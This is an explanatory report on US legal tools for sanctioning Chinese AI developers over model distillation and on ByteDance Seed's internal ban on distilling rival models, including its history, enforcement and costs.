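The usual basis for financial sanctions is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, then issues an executive order describing the conduct that can be sanctioned. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) decides which companies and people fit the description, normally after consulting other departments, and adds them to its list of Specially Designated Nationals.

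Bessent might not need a new executive order, because one from 2015, since amended, covers some theft by computer for commercial advantage. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argued in March that this order might already apply to distillation. The article still recommended a new one, partly because the 2015 order allows only a full asset freeze. A new order could start with milder steps, such as forbidding American cloud companies to rent AI training capacity to particular Chinese developers.

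IEEPA sets no standard of proof for naming a company. In practice, OFAC needs reason to believe that the company meets the order's criteria, and it can rely on press reports and classified intelligence. A company can sue, but judges ask only whether OFAC acted arbitrarily or without enough evidence in its file, and the government may show them classified material that the company never sees. Anthropic's account totals and network traces would probably be enough evidence, though they might look weak in a criminal trial.

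OFAC doesn't warn a company before listing it, because the company would move its money. As soon as the listing is published, American banks must freeze any of the company's property they hold, and Americans may not pay it, supply it or buy from it without a licence. The freeze extends automatically to any company in which blocked parties together own 50% or more. Foreign banks have less direct duties, but they usually drop a listed customer too, because most dollar payments pass through banks in the United States.

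A company can petition OFAC to remove it from the list by arguing that the listing was mistaken, showing that circumstances have changed, or offering to reorganise. The Russian aluminium producer Rusal left the list in January 2019, nine months after joining it, because Oleg Deripaska, the oligarch who was the Treasury's main target, cut his stake in Rusal's parent company from about 70% to below 45%. In the meantime, the Treasury kept extending licences that let customers keep dealing with Rusal, because an abrupt cut-off had disrupted the world aluminium market. The Treasury would face similar pressure over ByteDance, which has far more customers.

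### Whether a model's answers are trade secrets

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, is also a sanctions law, aimed at stolen technology. It requires the president to name foreign companies and individuals that knowingly took part in or profited from "significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans. The theft must also have contributed materially to a significant threat to national security or economic stability, or be reasonably likely to do so. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a March memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains that the president must then impose at least five of twelve sanctions on an offending company. These range from a full asset freeze to a limit on loans from American banks, and include placement on the Entity List. The president can waive them in the national interest.

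The government first used the act on 24 February 2026, a day after Anthropic's first accusations, against a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools an insider had stolen from an American defence contractor. It is much less clear that Claude's answers are secret, as those tools plainly were.

American law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A single answer from Claude seems to fail both tests, since Anthropic sends it to a customer who may publish it, and a breach of the terms of service does not make the answer a secret. The law also expressly allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it works, and distillation looks rather like that.

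The counter-argument rests on how many answers the distiller took and how it got them. Misrepresentation is an improper way to obtain a secret, and using fraudulent accounts involves misrepresentation. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking so many might amount to misappropriating the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Taking sixteen million answers from Claude is somewhat similar, but the insurance database existed before anyone copied it, while Claude's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them. The model's parameters do exist beforehand, but a distiller never obtains them.

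Developers often withhold some of the text in which a model works through a problem. Tricking a model into revealing this hidden reasoning comes much closer to taking a secret in the ordinary sense, because the model's owner deliberately conceals it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes new measures that Anthropic introduced in October to stop outsiders from extracting it.

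IAPS acknowledges that treating extracted capabilities as trade secrets would be a novel interpretation, and Just Security advises against relying first on this act for the same reason. Individual ordinary answers obtained in breach of terms are probably not trade secrets, and the case for large collections is arguable at best. The Treasury has little reason to test this interpretation while it can act under IEEPA without proving that anything was secret. Bessent named no statute in the remarks these outlets quote, and IAPS has asked the White House to say publicly which powers it intends to use.

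### How the Entity List works

The Commerce Department publishes the Entity List, but the End-User Review Committee decides who goes on it. Commerce chairs the committee, whose other members come from State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Adding a company takes a majority vote, so the Treasury, Bessent's department, cannot do it alone.

The committee works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a Commerce regulation, 15 CFR 744.11. To list a company, it needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The regulation's examples, such as obstructing inspections of how a buyer uses American goods, do not include distillation, but the committee can also list companies for other conduct.

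Commerce has used the list before against a company accused of stealing technology. In October 2018 it added the Chinese memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua, which the American company Micron was accusing of stealing designs. Commerce reasoned that a new Jinhua plant, probably built on American technology, threatened the survival of American suppliers to the military. American equipment makers pulled out and the plant stalled. A federal judge acquitted Jinhua of the related criminal charges in February 2024, but the acquittal did not take it off the list, because the committee never needed to prove a crime. Commerce could apply the same reasoning to distillation, with Anthropic and OpenAI in Micron's place.

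Once a listing takes effect, anyone supplying the company with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence. The requirement applies to foreign sellers too, and it covers advanced Nvidia chips even though they are made in Taiwan. Commerce usually presumes that it will refuse licences to supply Chinese technology companies.

The list restricts what a company receives, but it does not freeze its money or stop Americans from using its products. Commerce listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military through AI. SiliconANGLE overlooked that listing when it wrote that sanctions would be Washington's first direct move against Chinese model makers. Seventeen months after the listing, the chief executive of the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase publicly described halving AI costs by moving more employees to Zhipu's GLM models and Moonshot's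 Kimi, according to *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). Axios wrote that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively cut off US access without a licence, but Zhipu's listing did not have that effect.

Getting off the Entity List is harder than being put on it. Even a company wrongly accused of distillation would have to persuade the same committee that listed it. It can send a written request with its reasons, but removal takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can block it. The company cannot appeal the committee's decision, which the 2018 act also exempts from the ordinary court review of government decisions.

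### What ByteDance would lose

Financial sanctions would hurt ByteDance in far more places than a listing would. The comparison below assumes that the sanctions are a full freeze and that the listing is an ordinary one, with licences normally refused.

| Part of the business | Financial sanctions | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok in the United States | Freeze on ByteDance's minority stake and on the US companies it still owns | Little direct effect |
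| Dollar loans and payments | Almost complete loss, including through most foreign banks | No legal ban, though lenders may become wary |
| American chips | No purchases from American companies | No purchases without a licence |
| American investors and partners | No dealings without a licence | Investment and purchases from ByteDance still legal |

Under the deal that closed in January 2026, ByteDance kept 19.9% of the joint venture that manages American TikTok users' data, content moderation and the recommendation algorithm. The American software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi each took 15%. JD Vance, the vice-president, had valued the business at about $14 billion, which would make ByteDance's share worth roughly $2.8 billion. Investors have valued the whole of ByteDance at more than a hundred times that, so it could bear losing access to the stake.

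The joint venture would escape an automatic freeze because ByteDance's 19.9% stake is well below the 50% threshold, but its American managers could pay ByteDance dividends and fees for the algorithm only into a frozen account. ByteDance would lose more from TikTok's American advertising and online shopping businesses, which it kept in companies it majority-owns. A freeze would stop those businesses the same day. It would also hurt merchants and advertisers in the United States, and a deal that the Trump administration itself arranged. The Treasury would almost certainly issue licences to limit the damage, as it did for Rusal.

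ByteDance would also have an unusual legal defence, because IEEPA does not allow the president to restrict the exchange of "informational materials", such as films and publications, across borders. In 2020 two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's IEEPA restrictions on TikTok partly on this ground. ByteDance could argue that the exemption lets Apple and Google keep its apps in their stores, but it would have more trouble arguing that American companies may keep sending it advertising money.

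Outside the United States, ByteDance's main weakness is its reliance on the dollar. Press reports put its revenue from abroad at about $39 billion in 2024, a quarter of its total. ByteDance needs banks to collect that money, and few international banks would keep a customer whose dollar payments they could not process. It has also borrowed heavily in dollars, including roughly $10 billion from a group of international banks around the start of 2025. Losing access to new loans would matter less than losing payments, because ByteDance can finance a good deal from its large profits. Its business in China, which earns yuan and brings in most of its revenue, would largely continue.

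A freeze would also prevent American shareholders from selling their shares without a licence. Outside investors, including the American firms General Atlantic and Susquehanna, own about 60% of ByteDance. Employees who hold shares could no longer sell them to American buyers. Washington would have less reason to hesitate over sanctioning Chinese developers that rely on Chinese investors.

An Entity List designation, by contrast, would mainly hurt Seed. According to press reports in December 2025, ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) on infrastructure in 2026, including 85 billion yuan for AI processors. American export controls already kept the best chips out of China, but in January 2026 the administration began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese commercial buyers case by case instead of presuming denial. As Just Security points out, a listing with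 a presumption of denial would override that policy for the listed company. ByteDance would lose its chance to buy H200s, while unlisted competitors would keep theirs.

It is hard to say how much that would slow Seed. Zhipu released GLM-5, the model that outshone Seed 2.0, a year after Commerce listed it, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese processors. Both cases are imperfect guides, because Seed's main advantage over smaller Chinese teams is computing power, so limiting it would hurt Seed more than it hurt Zhipu. ByteDance also designs its own chips, and Commerce can attach stricter terms to a listing that stop foreign factories from using American tools to make a company's designs, as it did with the telecoms company Huawei in 2020.

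A listing alone would not stop ByteDance from renting American chips in data centres abroad, which the remote-access rule of November 2026 now restricts separately. It might also not cover ByteDance's subsidiaries. Just Security cites research by the risk intelligence company Kharon showing that some listed Chinese companies set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. In 2025 Commerce wrote a rule to extend each listing to companies at least 50% owned by a listed party, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Without that rule, Commerce has to name ByteDance's subsidiaries one by one. The rule would not extend a listing to the TikTok joint venture.

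### A bill written for distillation

Some members of Congress want a law that would avoid arguments over trade secrets. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 15 April by Michigan Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must evade access controls, use false credentials, or break terms that forbid training on the model's outputs, so a breach of contract alone would be enough.

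Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and coordination, their focus on particular skills, or their timing relative to the development of another model. Anthropic used much the same signs in February. The bill protects only closed models with American owners, so a Chinese company that distilled another Chinese company's model would not be committing an extraction attack, whether or not ByteDance's own policy allows it.

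Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to lead an assessment of who had carried out such attacks. The department would publish the offenders on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" for up to five years. The president could then freeze their assets under IEEPA but would not have to. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a May analysis in Just Security, argues that this discretion is a strength because the president could withhold sanctions in exchange for a promise to stop.

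The bill would require the review committee to vote within 210 days on adding companies to the Entity List. As introduced, though, it requires a vote only on companies that officials identify in follow-up reviews after completing the first assessment. If that assessment took its full 180 days, the required vote would cover only companies identified in the following month and leave out those in the main findings. This looks like a drafting mistake, and the committee that handled the bill has since amended it. The review committee could still list the other companies under its existing powers.

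Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects to tying federal sanctions to terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. She would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also warns that the public list would probably rely on what AI companies tell the government, without independent checks, and wants a published summary of the evidence for each name. That would matter to a company in ByteDance's position, because the bill as introduced has no procedure for listed companies to challenge their entries.

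The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April, according to *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) from the legislative tracker The Lobby. The bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. According to Just Security, Congress might add it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes.

Later proposals are milder or narrower. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported in October on a plan for NIST, the federal standards institute, to draw up guidance against distillation by foreign adversaries. The Senate's version of the defence bill would keep models from at least ten Chinese developers out of the Pentagon, as well as models substantially derived from them, including by distillation. Zhou's list of the ten does not include ByteDance, but if Seed distilled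 a model from Alibaba or Moonshot, the result might count as a derivative and fall under the ban.

### Why no listing has followed

The US government had Entity List additions ready before Bessent spoke. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a June Reuters report that the review committee had approved adding more than 100 companies in 2025, including DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. Additions are normally published after such a vote, but the administration held these back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

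American officials mainly alleged that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence services, not that it had distilled American models. Military support is a more familiar reason for a listing and probably easier to defend. If the administration would not publish its own committee's decision to list DeepSeek, a listing based on distillation, a newer and more disputed charge, faced at least as high a political barrier.

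Bessent's post briefly seemed to change this. In July, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, wrote that the administration "seems certain" to list some Chinese technology companies. Another Lawfare assessment, which has held up better, was more doubtful. It argued that action against named companies is constrained by the whole trade relationship between the two countries, and that the United States lacks the leverage to change Chinese AI developers' behaviour much. Zhou found that no company had been added to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. No such additions had been made public by early December either.

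Trade is the main explanation, but the companies' own defences may have reduced the urgency somewhat. Anthropic said in October that its new measures had cut how much reasoning outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. According to Zhou, David Sacks, who is influential on AI policy in Trump's circle, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for the government to step in. Washington increased the pressure in November through chip curbs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing capacity abroad.

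Washington can also apply that kind of pressure without accusing anybody of theft. To list a company over distillation, officials would have to defend a claim about that company's conduct, at least to each other, while a general chip rule would require them only to make a judgement about China. The threat against named companies remains, because the legal powers still exist and officials can still use the committee's vote on DeepSeek. But a ByteDance executive weighing the risk in December 2026 would have seen Washington threaten two measures for more than four months and use neither over distillation.

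### Opposition in America and in Beijing

Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with Bessent on the day of the Fox interview, telling Axios that there was "zero possibility" of Chinese companies running American ones off the road (Stanciuc, 2026, *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back*). Three days later, *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban on Chinese open source AI* (Liang, 2026) described him as increasingly forceful in arguing that American companies should remain free to use Chinese open models. Huang has an obvious interest in this, since Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China. He was still defending those sales when Congress questioned him in December (AsiaOne, 2026, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*).

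Start-ups object mainly because of cost. Gordon reports that in July a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3 and about 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In one week that month, Chinese models made up 57% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. That figure overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, because big companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But it shows why small firms were alarmed. Nearly 200 American start-ups urged the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

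An Entity List designation would not cut off that access, so the start-ups had more to fear from financial sanctions or from the outright ban on Chinese open models that Axios had reported the administration was considering. A company that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own servers sends Moonshot nothing and may never deal with it directly. If Moonshot's assets were frozen, the company's lawyers would still have to ask whether it could keep using the model under Moonshot's licence. Just Security calls this a hard question and suggests that the Treasury could resolve it by issuing a general licence, which permits a whole class of dealings.

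ByteDance would benefit less from this lobbying than its Chinese competitors. Almost all its language models are proprietary, and it is not among the six Chinese companies that Gordon names as leaders on OpenRouter. Losing Seed's models would hardly affect American start-ups. ByteDance's defenders in Washington would more likely be its shareholders, its partners in the TikTok venture, the merchants who sell through the app, and Nvidia. They have money and influence, but they would be defending a company that many members of Congress have spent years trying to push out of the country.

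On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said the threats had no factual basis or legal grounding, according to the ministry's official English version. The ministry cited the start-ups' appeal and promised "all necessary measures", which it did not list, against any action that caused "substantive harm to China's interests". CSET's independent translation has the same threshold of substantial harm, so the ministry seems to be warning against sanctions more than against further accusations. Beijing's response to the September advisory fits that reading, since it again threatened countermeasures only if Washington acted.

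The threat is credible even though American AI companies do little business in China that Beijing could take away. Just Security describes export controls on critical minerals as the most serious form of retaliation, because China has used them before and the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Such controls would hurt American manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI. Lawfare reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Those restrictions would have the same effect on the American start-ups as the US government action they feared, and ByteDance would again have less to lose than Moonshot or DeepSeek.

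## What ByteDance's rule forbids and how it is enforced

ByteDance has not published its no-distillation rule, so what is known of it comes from insiders' accounts, a few remarks by executives and a 2023 American exposé. The rule began that year as a ban on training data from OpenAI only, whose models ByteDance's engineers had already been using. By the end of July 2026, it covered every rival's models, including those anyone can download. In between, Seed's researchers reportedly asked management at least three times to relax it.

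### The first ban, in 2023

The account of the earliest events comes from Luo Yihang's anonymous sources, as reported in English by Pekingnology. In 2023, while ByteDance was still trying out different approaches to language models, some of its engineers used answers from OpenAI's GPT models in research on a smaller model. That April, ByteDance introduced checks on the use of the GPT API. The model team then told staff not to include GPT-generated material in the training data for ByteDance's models.

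Later the company sampled its own models' outputs and measured how closely they resembled GPT's answers, partly to find out whether data annotators, who write and label training examples, had quietly used GPT to do their work. Checks on the company's API use would not have caught this, because an annotator can copy answers from a personal account.

ByteDance has not described the test. A simple version would give a ByteDance model and GPT the same prompts and count the five-word sequences that their answers share. Suppose an older ByteDance model, known to be free of GPT data, shares 4% of its sequences with GPT on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across answers. That is too much variation to judge from a single answer, but over 1,000 prompts for each ByteDance model, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of only about 0.22 points, so a newer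 model that averages 5% would stand out clearly. The test would not show where the resemblance came from, because a lazy annotator, an engineer distilling on purpose or a web crawl full of ChatGPT text could each raise the average.

### What The Verge found

In December 2023, The Verge's *ByteDance is secretly using OpenAI's tech to build a competitor* reported, based on internal documents, that ByteDance's effort to build a large language model, then called Project Seed, had relied on OpenAI's API in nearly every phase of development, including training and evaluation. Staff regularly used up their allowance of requests. On Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging service, they discussed how to "whitewash" the evidence through "data desensitization". OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competing models, and Microsoft, which sold ByteDance its access, had the same policy.

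The exposé is also the best evidence that ByteDance had a ban in 2023. According to the documents, the company had ordered the team a few months earlier to stop using GPT-generated text in "any stage of model development". The Verge was not trying to make ByteDance look good, and its report appeared too early for anyone to have invented the order to impress American officials in 2026.

The dates do not quite match, however. The Verge places the order around the time Chinese regulators approved Doubao at the end of August, about four months after the April checks. Perhaps ByteDance repeated an instruction that staff had ignored. The company's own date falls between the two. Its spokesperson, Jodi Seth, said that ByteDance had used GPT-generated data to annotate the model early on and had removed it from the training data around the middle of the year. This amounts to conceding that the model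 learned from GPT, since it was trained on GPT's annotations.

Seth added that ByteDance had a licence from Microsoft, used GPT in products outside China and ran Doubao on its own model. ByteDance called its use of OpenAI's API "very limited", according to AI Business' *TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI's API to Build Rival Models*.

After the article appeared, OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account and said it would investigate, though it described ByteDance's use as "minimal". That is hard to reconcile with staff hitting their limits. OpenAI may have been describing only the account ByteDance held with it directly, while most of the requests went through Microsoft. A Microsoft spokesperson explained the company's rules but did not discuss ByteDance's conduct. 胡说成理 points out that OpenAI had still not announced a finding by August 2026.

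The Verge reported that even after the order, ByteDance was still using the API to evaluate the model behind Doubao, which also broke OpenAI's and Microsoft's terms. One insider said the staff "really just don't want to get caught". That is one person's opinion, but the talk of whitewashing makes it believable.

Zhu Wenjia, the manager who explained in December 2026 why Seed does not distill, led Project Seed when its use of GPT made a ban necessary. An unnamed executive at a rival Chinese company told Leiphone's *赌注十万亿* (2026) that ByteDance had also distilled at first, until Zhang had a painful rethink and decided to take the long road. A competitor's hearsay would be weak evidence alone, but the claim that ByteDance distilled at first agrees with the documents and with Seth's statement.

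### Three attempts to relax the rule

Debate over distillation continued inside Seed after the ban. Luo's sources describe at least three major debates from 2025 onwards, but 胡说成理 warns that this account rests on a single outlet and that outsiders cannot verify it. The general picture has some independent support. According to 杨, the employees who spoke to The Information described a long-running argument, and Zhu has confirmed that Seed discussed distillation before deciding against it. The number of debates, their dates and the details of each proposal still depend on Luo's sources.

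The first debate followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Some Seed researchers believed they had comparable talent and computing power but no language model that reasoned as well. There was already unconfirmed speculation that DeepSeek had trained on American models' outputs. The researchers asked why ByteDance should refuse to do the same if it had worked so well for a competitor.

They proposed supplementing Seed's training data with answers from leading closed American models, mainly to improve reasoning. Seed would still do its own pretraining. Management rejected the proposal, and Pekingnology gives no reason for this first refusal. Leiphone writes that Zhang wanted Seed to learn how to think and not to imitate R1's rambling written reasoning. That would be an odd reason to reject a proposal about American models, so either Leiphone's source was describing a different suggestion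 or the writer simplified the story. R1 would have been convenient to distill in any case, since DeepSeek had released it under a licence that permits distillation.

The second debate came around the end of 2025, when the leading American laboratories were installing large numbers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American export rules kept out of China. ByteDance had trained its video generator, Seedance 2.0, on large numbers of H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with the rules. By Nvidia's published figures, a B200 from the Blackwell family performs about 15 times as many operations per second as an H20 in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training.

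Supporters of distillation now argued that Seed could make up for missing chips with better data. A frontier model's answers are the product of another company's computing. Seed could also learn from them which approaches work, rather than spend scarce training runs testing every alternative. This argument won much broader support than the first, and 胡说成理 says it nearly became the consensus inside Seed. Top management again withheld approval. According to Leiphone, ByteDance chose to put another 200 billion yuan into computing and to expand data centres in Ulanqab and Huailai, in northern China.

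Retellings of this second debate contain some errors. 胡说成理 dates it to the end of 2025 but attributes the researchers' alarm partly to the progress of American models up to Claude 4.8, which it says Anthropic released in May 2026. The chip shortage is enough to explain the alarm.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off the third and most heated debate. According to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, K3 scored 1,679 points on Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on web programming, and was the first open-weight model to rank above every closed model there. Moonshot had less money, fewer people and less computing power than ByteDance. Seed's researchers again proposed collecting outputs from frontier models, this time systematically and in large volumes: reasoning, code, examples of tool use and answers to complex tasks.

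This time somebody also suggested a compromise in which Seed would distill only open-weight models. This would avoid the conduct that Anthropic had complained about and much of the legal risk. The proposal was sensible if the only concern was staying out of trouble, and it won a good deal of support inside Seed.

Zhang rejected it. According to Luo's sources, he said Seed could not distill either closed or open-weight models. If LatePost dated the July meeting correctly, K3's release and Zhang's remarks at the meeting were only about a week apart. The dispute was one reason for calling the meeting.

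Accounts differ on who was behind the first two refusals. Leiphone writes that Zhang refused all three times, but Pekingnology names Zhang only for the third and attributes the second to top management. 胡说成理 infers that Zhang was also behind the first, because Zhang had been sitting in on Seed's technical reviews. This is a plausible guess, since few others at ByteDance could overrule a near-consensus in its best-funded research team.

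### What the rule covers now

After the July meeting, Seed issued a more explicit policy against distilling open-weight models, including K3. The following summary combines that policy with the earlier ban.

| Practice at Seed | Position under the rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on GPT outputs | Forbidden since 2023 | The Verge's documents and Seth's statement; only insiders for the April date |
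| Training on other closed rivals' outputs | Forbidden | Insiders; Zhu confirms in general terms that Seed does not distill |
| Training on open-weight rivals' outputs | Forbidden, explicitly so since July 2026 | Insiders only |
| Self-distillation | Allowed | Insiders only |
| Testing Seed's models against rivals' models | Unclear | The Verge on evaluation with GPT in 2023 |

The table also shows that dating the whole rule to 2023, as The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (2026) does, is a little misleading. Luo's sources describe a ban that year concerning GPT, then the obvious model to copy. Management extended the same principle to other models as they became worth distilling. If everyone at Seed had understood the 2023 ban to cover open-weight models, the July 2026 compromise would have been a strange suggestion, and Seed would not have needed a new policy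 to rule it out.

Several practices fall between clear distillation and ordinary research. An engineer might use Claude to grade answers for use in training, as DeepSeek allegedly did, or use a rival's coding assistant to write training software. The rule, as reported, bars Seed from turning competitors' models into "teachers". That probably covers the grading but not the programming, though only ByteDance could confirm it.

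Purchased data is another weak spot. According to 王, Zhu said in December that Seed was putting a lot of effort into building its own data pipelines and buying data in compliance with the rules. A supplier's annotators can use ChatGPT or Kimi as easily as ByteDance's own could in 2023. The rule would presumably forbid knowingly buying data made this way, but Seed would have to recognise it first.

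Seed also cannot keep all model-written text out of its web data. In May 2026, developers found that Claude Opus 4.8, when asked in Chinese what model it was, sometimes answered DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. 胡说成理 reports that most technical observers blamed AI-written Chinese text on the web, not deliberate distillation by Anthropic. Because Seed crawls the same web, it can realistically promise only that it does not choose a rival's model as a teacher, not that its training set is free of rivals' outputs.

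### How ByteDance looks for violations

According to Luo's sources, ByteDance started searching for suspected cases of distillation after the July meeting, partly by running technical checks on API use. 胡说成理 describes this as a retrospective search, which suggests the company was looking for earlier violations as well as new ones. Nobody has published how the checks work.

ByteDance can catch its own staff more easily than Anthropic can, because it controls both their company accounts and the training data. It could route every request to an outside model through one gateway, record who sent it and look for scripts that send thousands of similar prompts. It could also store a fingerprint of each answer and search Seed's training files for matches. An exact match would be far better evidence than a general resemblance to GPT, though rewriting the answers would defeat a simple search.

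Open-weight models are harder to police. If a researcher runs K3 on a cluster inside the company, checks on outside API traffic will miss it, so ByteDance would need records of which models its own machines run and what they generate. Some of that use is legitimate, because Seed has to compare competitors' models with its own. Answers from these comparisons can become training data if someone copies them into the wrong folder.

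Pekingnology's account mentions no outside auditor, no penalties and no violations uncovered by the checks. The only evidence so far that Seed's staff follow the rule is insiders' descriptions of the checks and Zhu's general statement. The 2023 episode is a reason for caution, since ByteDance had a written order then too, and The Verge still heard that staff were using GPT in ways OpenAI prohibited.

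### The price of abstaining

Seed's language models ranked poorly in the summer of 2026. Leiphone reported on 7 August that Seed 2.1 Pro was 21st in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was second, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max fourth, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 seventh and DeepSeek's V4 Flash eighth. The Next Web also described ByteDance's programming model, Doubao-Seed-Code, and its coding tool, Trae, as weaker than GLM 5 and the older Kimi K2.

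Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive, told a company-wide meeting on 6 August that the gap between its language models and the leading foreign ones had widened somewhat, according to 胡说成理. Zhu conceded in December that ByteDance was not at the front and, 邓 and 张 report, that it could end up in a very passive position or suffer badly if it fell behind by building everything itself.

The rule's share of the gap is much harder to estimate. According to 杨's summary, ByteDance employees told The Information that colleagues saw the refusal to distill as one cause of the lag. They know the work well, but people who lost an internal argument might be inclined to blame the decision. Zhu's remark that distillation is the easiest way to a strong model within a few months suggests that the rule delays Seed by months, at least on each new skill that competitors can acquire by distilling.

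This explanation may only partly apply to K3, the model that embarrassed Seed most. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited changes to its architecture and training, according to 李. Huang said that with a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters, Moonshot got as much out of 20 trillion tokens of training data as it would otherwise have got from 40 trillion. Moonshot has an interest in saying this, but Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 publicly, also accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. If Huang and Ball are right, Seed was behind partly because Moonshot had better engineering, and relaxing the rule would have closed only some of the gap.

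The cost of the data that the rule forbids can be estimated. Zhu said that producing 100 trillion usable synthetic tokens might take 1,000 trillion generated ones. If Seed wanted three trillion usable distilled tokens, in line with Zhu's "few trillion", and also had to discard nine in ten, it would have to generate 30 trillion. At the July prices that Gordon collected, those would cost about $26 million from DeepSeek's V4 Pro or $450 million from Kimi K3. ByteDance's 2026 budget for AI infrastructure exceeds 200 billion yuan, or about $29 billion, according to Leiphone. The forbidden data would thus have cost between 0.1% and 1.6% of that budget, which helps explain why researchers kept asking for it.

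The rule allows Seed to distill its own models instead, but they are weaker teachers in the areas where Seed most needs help. ByteDance is therefore relying on scale. The Financial Times reported that it was discussing a model with 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for K3, although Leiphone reported that the project was at an early stage and might never lead to a release. Zhu confirmed only that the next generation would be larger. A model that size needs more high-quality data as well as more computing power, and Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that Seed is building its own expertise in generating and filtering that data.

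### What ByteDance has to show for its approach

ByteDance does much better in video and in the size of its audience. Seedance 2.0 can generate 60 seconds of high-resolution video with matching sound and synchronise lips to speech in eight languages. Leiphone connects this success to the refusal to distill, arguing that a distilled model inherits its teacher's way of dividing data into tokens, which would have limited Seed's freedom to design a system that handles text, images and sound together.

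The argument does not apply to the kind of distillation that Seed's researchers reportedly proposed. A student model can use any method to split a teacher's plain-text output into tokens. Seed could have trained a language model on Claude's answers and still designed its video tokens from scratch. Seedance shows that ByteDance can build a leading model with restricted chips, which makes Zhang's patience with the language models easier to understand.

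The case that avoiding distillation benefits Seed is stronger in basic research. At the end of 2024, Seed published Hyper-Connections, which changes how information passes from one layer of a neural network to the next. Most language models use a single stream, and Seed widened this into several parallel streams. In the speech that 王 reproduced, Zhu said this made one type of model learn 1.8 times as fast, and that DeepSeek had developed the idea further and used it in V4. DeepSeek, which American agencies accuse of distillation, was therefore building on Seed's original work. Seed might have done the same research while also distilling, as DeepSeek allegedly did, but the example fits Zhu's claim that the team learns more by solving problems itself.

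Doubao had 345 million monthly users by March 2026, more than Qwen's 166 million and DeepSeek's 127 million combined, according to The Next Web. Only ChatGPT had more among AI apps worldwide. Doubao's popularity comes largely from ByteDance's experience in building and promoting consumer apps, not from the no-distillation rule. But a company with that many users can withstand a few quarters of poor leaderboard results, which a start-up that needs to raise money may not survive.

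Those users help improve the model less than you would expect from their number. Zhu said the leading American laboratories get more high-value data back from their users. A programmer who spends an hour correcting an AI agent's work provides a much better training example than someone asking Doubao for a recipe, and ByteDance's coding products have struggled to win programmers as customers.

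## Whether American pressure explains the rule

American pressure probably contributed to ByteDance's first, narrow ban in 2023, though more through OpenAI's terms of use than through anything the US government did. It explains much less of Zhang's decision in July 2026 to keep the rule and extend it to open-weight models, and there was a serious technical reason for that decision. ByteDance could have had different reasons for the 2023 ban, the July decision and the publicity in August, though arguments about motive often treat them as one event.

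### What the two sets of sources claim

According to The Information's sources, training on American models' outputs would give Washington a new complaint against ByteDance, which had already been through years of trouble over TikTok and still had a lot to lose in the United States. Shopifreaks attributes this reasoning to the two employees who attended the July meeting, but Pekingnology quotes The Information as attributing it to "people close to the company". The difference matters because an employee at the meeting might have heard a manager give the reason, while a person close to the company could be an investor making an educated guess.

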